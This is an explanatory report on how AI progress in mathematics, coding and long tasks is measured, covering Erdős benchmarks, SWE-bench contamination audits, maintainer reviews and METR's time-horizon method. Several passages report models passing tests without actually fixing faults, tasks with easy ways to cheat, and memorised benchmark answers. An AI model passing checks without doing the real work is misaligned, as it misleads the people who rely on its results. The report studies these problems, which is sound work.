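The AI contributed more of the ideas in this case. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, quotes the paper in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Its three authors write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra), and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument. So experts checked the proof in the traditional way, by working through it.

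On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results. Three papers support the security of certain lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. The Record, a security news site, reports in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

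A Lean check establishes that the algorithm works as stated, but people had to judge what it means for cryptography in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two US standards based on lattices, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

### The missing count of failed attempts

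Results like these are valuable because they establish that AI could do a certain thing by a certain date, but they do not give a success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a lecture in which Tao complained that companies announce successes but not failures, so the public has "a numerator without a denominator". The companies also often leave out the cost, the number of attempts and how much people helped. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in August 2026, it said each had cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say on how many other problems it had spent $2,000 without finding a solution. In June, even Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on its open problems.

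A growing number of successes may just mean that more people are trying. If the average chance of success stayed the same, six times as many attempts would be expected to produce six times as many solutions, with no improvement in the models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose about sixfold, from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, although some of that rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose it.

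In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems and gave a rough count of the problems its model had attempted, which Leech and colleagues report as about 4,000. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems. That is about 6% of the problems attempted. It claims to have solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. A typical result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, but the 7/8 theorem came from a different procedure.

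These figures are still provisional. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It published its prompts for only ten.

### The same model on two fixed lists

The Erdős benchmark uses a set of problems chosen in advance, so a model's successes can be reported as a share of its attempts. Paul Erdős was a twentieth-century mathematician who posed hundreds of problems that vary widely in difficulty. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered the most interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help and limits of $300 and 72 hours.

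A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 settled none. Astra settled one of the two in all six attempts and the other in all four. These repeated results make the difference more convincing, though a gap of two problems would normally be too small to rank models by.

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra extra attempts, many with larger budgets, and it settled three more conjectures. One was a problem that Erdős described as perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction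 of 2^n. The successful attempts at this problem cost $405 and $1,384, so neither counts towards the benchmark score. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures settled.

First Proof, a nonprofit project, uses easier research problems whose solutions are known to their authors but unpublished. For its October 2026 round, it chose ten problems with solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human input, and thirty experts then met to grade the anonymised proofs. According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold that calls Astra many times, answered nine correctly for $1,888. Each had answered two fewer in the previous round, at a higher cost, but on different problems. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, got none right for about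 $2,000.

| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | about 234 in full, by OpenAI's count | about 3 hours of computing per typical result |
| Erdős benchmark, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | about $20,000 |
| First Proof, GPT-6 Astra alone | 10 | 7 | $36 |
| First Proof, Astra in ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | $1,888 |

Versions of one model scored 3% on one list of research problems and 70% on another. Part of the gap comes from the format, since First Proof accepts proofs in ordinary prose while the Erdős benchmark requires them in Lean, but most of it probably comes from the choice of problems. A figure for the share of research mathematics that AI can do is therefore meaningful only if the list of problems is specified.

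### Why difficulty has no common unit

Calculating a growth rate requires a scale on which one problem counts as twice as hard as another, and open problems do not have one. The difficulty of other tasks can be measured by how long they take people, but no person has solved an open problem. The number of years a problem has gone unsolved is a poor substitute, since some Erdős problems stayed open for decades because hardly anyone had tried them.

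The length of a formal proof is not a reliable measure of mathematical difficulty. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep. The proof took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the extra length came from one known theorem that Lean's library lacked, so the line count reflects gaps in the library as much as the difficulty of the mathematics.

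Running new models on Bloom's list under the same rules would show whether they solve more of it, even without a unit for measuring difficulty. But the list becomes less useful as its problems are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. Future models may learn those solutions in training, so Epoch AI will have to compare models on the remaining problems. The easier problems will probably be solved first, so a much stronger model could still solve a smaller share of what is left.

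### Diagnosis and the replication of experiments

A correct proof settles a mathematical question. There is less evidence from the empirical sciences, partly because experiments are slower to run and harder to grade. Medical diagnosis falls in between, because evaluators can use past cases with known diagnoses.

Microsoft published a study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 that tested its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests before deciding on a diagnosis, which is closer to practice than reading a complete case summary. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and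 47%.

The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary medicine. The journal's cases are unusual, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist, so 36% understates what a hospital can do. Some of the journal's published cases could also be in a model's training data. The system's lead narrowed from 47 points to 33 on the typical cases but was still large. Because the cases were simulated, nobody had to examine a patient or keep one stable while waiting for a test result. The study is strong evidence about reasoning from clinical information, but it does not measure whether patients would recover more often.

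In replication tests, an agent carries out experiments itself. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace and colleagues at OpenAI gave agents 20 machine-learning papers and asked them to write code from scratch that reproduced the results. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model checked how many each agent had met. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, researchers who had or were pursuing machine-learning doctorates scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

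Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are a baseline from April 2025 and don't show what current agents can do. Machine learning is also an unusually convenient science for an agent because the whole experiment runs on a computer. A chemist or biologist has to prepare samples, wait for results and work out whether a surprising measurement is a discovery or a lab error.

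## Coding benchmarks and whether passing code is usable

SWE-bench is a benchmark made from bugs that programmers have already fixed in open-source projects. In these projects, a user who finds a bug files an issue, a programmer proposes a change (a pull request), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 issues, along with the pull requests that resolved them, from 12 popular Python projects.

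### From bug report to score

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue reports that Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. The evaluators restore the repository to its state before the fix and give the agent the text of the issue. The agent searches the code, finds the pattern that usernames must match, and writes a patch (a set of edits) that changes it. The human programmer replaced `$`, which permits a final line break, with `\Z`, which does not.

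A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen on the patched code. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. For this task, one such test could check that Django rejects a username that ends with a line break. Tests in the second set passed before the fix and should still pass, which catches patches that break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

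Evaluators also have to hide the human fix, which is in the later history of the same repository. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its staff delete everything dated after the issue and block network access.

Some of the original tasks were unfair. Some tests accepted only one of several reasonable solutions to a vague issue, and others failed because of the computer they ran on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500. These make up SWE-bench Verified, and for about two years most developers quoted a score on it when they released a model.

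In 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full set. On the Verified set, which is easier because it excludes the unfair tasks, the highest score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, using Anthropic's figures. The benchmark is now saturated, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed".

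### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

When progress slowed in early 2026, OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). That share doesn't apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark, because the audit covered only those that o3 did not solve consistently.

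In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests load a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different one fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the issue didn't describe. For example, a programmer had fixed three issues in SymPy, a mathematics library, with one pull request. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

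The audit makes the later scores look odd. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model lacking that knowledge could score no more than about 84%. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82. A strong model might pass some of them by guessing what a project's programmers would call a new function, or it might have seen the answers.

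Contamination is a particular risk for SWE-bench because the issues, fixes and release notes are public and can easily end up in training data. OpenAI found the first signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

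OpenAI then looked for contamination in every task. It gave GPT-5 the issue, the human fix and the tests, and had it question another model over 15 turns to draw out any memorized details. One judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. The models questioned, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could all reproduce the fix or the exact wording of at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited the change from `$` to `\Z` when given only the username task's ID.

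This method can prove that a model has seen a solution, but it cannot measure how much the exposure raised the model's score. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure in training, stopped reporting its scores and asked other developers to do the same. The conclusion is more convincing for the last 10 or 15 points than for the whole rise. The fixes were already public in 2023, when the best model solved 2% of the tasks, so models must also have become much better at fixing bugs.

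### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. According to Scale Labs, it has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The tasks are longer and typically ask for a new feature. As in SWE-bench, a solution must pass new tests and keep passing the old ones.

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro benchmark is new mainly in how it guards against contamination, where models have already seen the test code in training. Its 731 public tasks come from projects with licences such as the GPL, whose conditions on reuse may deter AI developers from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from startups' private code. *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solved about 23% of the public tasks at launch, when most leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.1 solved 17.8% of the private tasks, compared with 22.7% of the public ones. It may have seen some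 of the public code in training, or the private tasks may simply be harder.

Eight months later, the best score on the public tasks was 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. Five engineers reviewed each one and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public set. AI agents supervised by a researcher checked the same tasks and judged 200 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

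Some of these faults raise scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Most of the other faults lower scores because correct solutions fail. They affect roughly a quarter of the tasks, yet LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.0% in November 2026, a figure from Anthropic. Either a model that guesses well can still pass many of the broken tasks, or contamination has affected this benchmark too. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but it was much rarer than in the Verified set, and no model could recite a complete fix.

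Developers choose their own scaffolds for scores such as the 93.0%. Scale AI runs models in a single scaffold, and the best result on its leaderboard in November 2026 was 61.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1, according to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*. The two scores come from different models, so the gap between them does not show how much the choice of scaffold affects a score.

### Terminal-Bench

People write Terminal-Bench's tasks for the benchmark, so there is no earlier pull request for a model to have memorised. The agent works in a terminal, a window for typing commands. Tasks include configuring a network, analysing data and dealing with a security hole. Each has an isolated environment, a human-verified solution and tests of the result.

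Recent versions of Terminal-Bench go well beyond ordinary programming. An agent may have to submit a trained model, a database, a formal proof, a mechanical design or a musical score. A program copies these files to a separate environment and grades them there. Agents can use the internet but are instructed not to search for solutions, an approach the Terminal-Bench team calls "surprisingly effective".

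Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists five versions between May 2025 and August 2026. The same model, Claude Fable 5, scored 83.8% on version 2.1, 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0. Version 3.0 had new and harder tasks because scores on the old ones had bunched near the top. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team gave agents eight hours for every task, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the removed tasks had become so easy that all the latest models solved them every time, and another two had solutions online.

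Scores are therefore comparable only within a version. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 4.0 includes five Claude models that all ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 23.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 53.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 64.8% |

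The margins of error are 3 or 4 points, which is too wide to separate some neighbouring models but much smaller than the 41-point rise over four months. The price of a given score also fell. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released less than a month apart, both solved 58.2% of the tasks, but the full run cost about $3,300 with Astra and $600 with Sol.

The highest scores in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* are 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Stronger models could still score higher. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so each one is worth about 1.5 points.

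### Whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, requires an agent to rebuild an entire program without seeing its code. The agent can run the original program without limit, read the documentation and see some example tests. Fixing a bug means changing a few lines of an existing design, but here the agent has to design and write its own version, often in a different programming language.

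The grader runs both versions on hundreds or thousands of inputs and compares what they print. The agent passes only if every output matches exactly. It never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't pass by storing a table of expected answers. Grading happens on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so the agent's version can't call it.

The 25 programs include file utilities, compression tools and interpreters for programming languages. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in June 2026, at 56%. The MirrorCode team estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model could rebuild the most complex programs. The 19-day run in its title cost $2,600 and involved no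 human help.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt Gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, but nobody timed a person doing it. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. They count as failures under the benchmark's rules, although a biologist would probably never notice the difference.

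The original code of most of these programs was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others that they had memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, but it may have helped.

Two demonstrations in early 2026 produced much more code. In one, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. After two weeks and about $20,000 of computing, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux, a widely used operating system. Carlini did not have to specify much, because C has a published standard and large test suites. The agents could also compare their output with that of GCC, an established compiler. Their compiler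 still relied on GCC for one part of building Linux, and it produced slow programs. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had agents work for about a week on a web browser, a type of program whose behavior public standards specify in detail. The agents wrote over a million lines of code. At first, programmers who downloaded the code could not get it to compile. A later version displayed real web pages, with visible faults. The line count was therefore a poor guide to how much of the browser worked.

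In all these projects, the hard question of what the program should do was already settled, and the agents could check their work against the answer thousands of times. A company that wants a new product usually has neither a complete specification nor a working version to compare with. MirrorCode also does not measure whether a person could understand or extend the new code.

### What maintainers would merge

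Maintainers are responsible for the code they accept, so they consider more than whether it passes the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the 296, 265 had passed the tests, and METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good patches, which they rarely were.

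The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing who or what had written each one. They accepted 68% of them, even though all 47 had gone into the real projects. Some of the rejections must therefore reflect differences of taste or changes in a project's standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

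Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as good if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The gap for the models stayed about the same, so fussiness over final details is not the main explanation for it.

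Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported fault, which means the benchmark's tests had missed a real error. The mix of problems changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

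The agents were at a disadvantage to human contributors because they got one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems. Other conditions favored the agents. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require, and the human patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the rejection rate for current models may be lower.

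Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, turned this kind of review into a benchmark. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero. The grader runs tests, checks that the agent changed only what it needed to, and uses a language model to judge the style. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail.

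In one task, a maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had listed this as a reason to refuse the patch.

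Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 of Cognition's tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. It scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Stricter grading explains only part of the difference, because Cognition's tasks are also harder. Cognition keeps them private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check whether the maintainers' demands are reasonable.

The share of tasks that yield a usable patch equals the share that pass the tests times the share of passing patches that a maintainer would accept. If maintainers accept half of passing patches and a model's test score rises from 40% to 80%, its usable share rises from 20% to 40%. Over that range, a higher score is good evidence of more usable code unless the acceptance rate falls. METR found weak signs that the usable share was growing about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the difference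 was no longer significant when it counted only models that were the best at their release.

Test scores near the top of the scale are a poor measure of how much code is usable. If a model passes 95% of the tests and maintainers accept half of its passing patches, about 48% of its patches are usable. Raising the test score to 100% would add only 2 or 3 points to that share. If a successor had the same 95% score but maintainers accepted three quarters of its passing patches, the usable share would rise to 71%. Reviewers would still have to read every passing patch, because a quarter would be unacceptable, so their workload would hardly change.

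## How the task-completion time horizon is measured

In March 2025, METR proposed measuring tasks of very different sizes by human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which METR estimates that the model has an even chance of success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

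METR chose task length as its measure of difficulty because agents often seem to have the skills and knowledge for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). As this would predict, models succeeded less often on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time humans took accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. A horizon in hours would mean little if this relationship were weak.

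### The tasks

The original suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The other 66, called Software Atomic Actions, are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them to measure models from before 2023.

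One of the shortest tasks, at about 3 seconds, is a multiple-choice question in which the model has to pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from `run.sh`, `run.txt`, `run.py` and `run.md`. A 56-minute task is to write a Python program that converts data files from one format to another. The agent has to infer the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the agent gets a program that tests trading methods on past data and has to make it about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, while keeping all its functions.

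Kwa and colleagues think that a task that takes about ten minutes can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common package. Tasks start to be worth paying for on their own when they take about an hour.

A program grades every task. Some tasks produce a continuous score, which METR converts to a pass or fail using human results. For HCAST, the pass mark is the target METR also set for people. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

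Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A better example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to work as quickly as they could.

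METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. If three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean suits a scale on which each doubling counts as an equal step, and it is less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary average is.

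Of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 (51%) succeeded. The people who would have needed the longest were probably the most likely to give up, so the human times for hard tasks may be too short. Because people also failed often, an agent's 50% success rate should not be compared with a professional who always succeeds.

The human times are probably too long in one respect, because the people timed were new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a small set of changes to METR's own projects. AI agents did about as well on these changes as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

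METR had no human timings for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated those times.

### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks. Staff use these to choose a scaffold and fix problems unrelated to the model's ability, such as an error in how it calls a tool. They then run the model with that scaffold on a separate test set and check afterwards that it had enough tokens.

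Each agent attempts every task several times, about eight times in the original study and six in METR's later ones. These repeated attempts show that a 50% success rate can combine tasks the agent always completes with tasks it always fails. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which was close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of these tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

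Many of the tasks come in families of close variants, and a large family could dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues reduce this effect by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of four, each task counts half as much as a task that stands alone, so the whole family counts as two tasks.

### From success rates to a horizon

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of the agent's successes and failures. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is

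ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t).

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is positive when success is more likely than failure and zero when the two are equally likely. Since log₂(1) is 0, a is the log-odds on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. A statistical program chooses the a and b that best fit the results.

At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so a = b × log₂(t) and

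50% horizon = 2^(a/b).

Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with the horizon h in it directly, as b × (log h − log t).

GPT-5 makes a convenient example, because two published figures are enough to recover its whole curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, quotes METR's original estimates of 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The log-odds therefore fall by 1.386 between 25 minutes and 137 minutes, which is a stretch of log₂(137/25) = 2.45 doublings. This gives

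b = 1.386 / 2.45 ≈ 0.56  and  a = b × log₂(137) ≈ 4.0.

For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes and log₂(t) is 8.91. The log-odds are about −1.02, which gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of success. The same curve gives it a 66% chance on a one-hour task. Each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57, so GPT-5's chances fall gradually as tasks get longer, both below and above its horizon of a little over two hours.

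The formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty, whether from 3 minutes to 6 or from 3 hours to 6. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He used item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from a table of results, and replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one. Elsewhere it was close to METR's straight line.

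A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Fithian's correction leaves METR's formula roughly unchanged for tasks longer than half an hour, the ones that matter for current models.

### Human time and running time

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work on its own. According to METR's results page, an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a small part of that time. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. They look up fewer things and often write a whole program in one go where a person would build it in stages. METR does not publish the agents' times, because they depend heavily on the set-up and on the company that runs the model.

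The two quantities can also differ in the other direction, because mistakes make an agent run for longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, and notes that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation run. In its main example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside its workspace. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

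A high token count is no better as a sign of difficulty. Agents running Vending-Bench, another benchmark, can use more than 20 million tokens on a series of simple decisions. A developer's announcement that an agent worked for many hours without help shows only that the agent kept going. Calculating a horizon also requires knowing how long the task would have taken a person and how often such runs succeed.

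### The trend over release dates

METR plots each frontier model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025 and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. METR also tried linear growth in the horizon and a hyperbolic curve, which grows faster than an exponential, but both fitted the data much worse. METR could not usefully fit a curve that levels off, because the data showed no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

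The slope of this line is more certain than the height of any point on it. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models. If the suite happens to contain many that suit models, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, but the doubling time will stay the same. Even a tenfold error in all the horizons would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by just under two years, because it equals 3.3 doublings of 207 days each.

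To see what had improved, Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only 2. O1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, but its failures came from harder tasks because it had solved many of the easier ones.

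The study also checked whether the trend depended on the choice of tasks. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the human times explain part of the difference. The SWE-bench times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code, and they may be too low, especially for easy bugs. Weaker models, which solve mostly easy bugs, would then get horizons that are too short, making progress from weaker to stronger models look faster than it was.

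The researchers also checked whether messiness affected the results by rating the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But their success rate rose at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

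### TH1.1 and the horizons of 2023 to 2026

METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon only if its task suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. By late 2025, the best models were passing most of TH1, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR replaced it with TH1.1 in January 2026. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. The new suite had 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat.

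METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. It ran some models in both, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. On the old tasks, it was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. o3's longer horizon under TH1.1 therefore came from the change of tasks.

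The table keeps METR's three suites apart. TH2 is the suite of November 2026.

| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 | TH2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | – |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min | 101 min | – |
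| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | – | – | about a working week |

A time horizon should be reported with the name of its task suite. GPT-5's horizon was 55% higher on TH1.1 in January 2026 than on TH1 in August 2025, although the model had not changed. Comparing its TH1.1 figure with another model's TH1 figure would misstate the gap between the models by almost three months of progress at the pace METR has measured since 2023.

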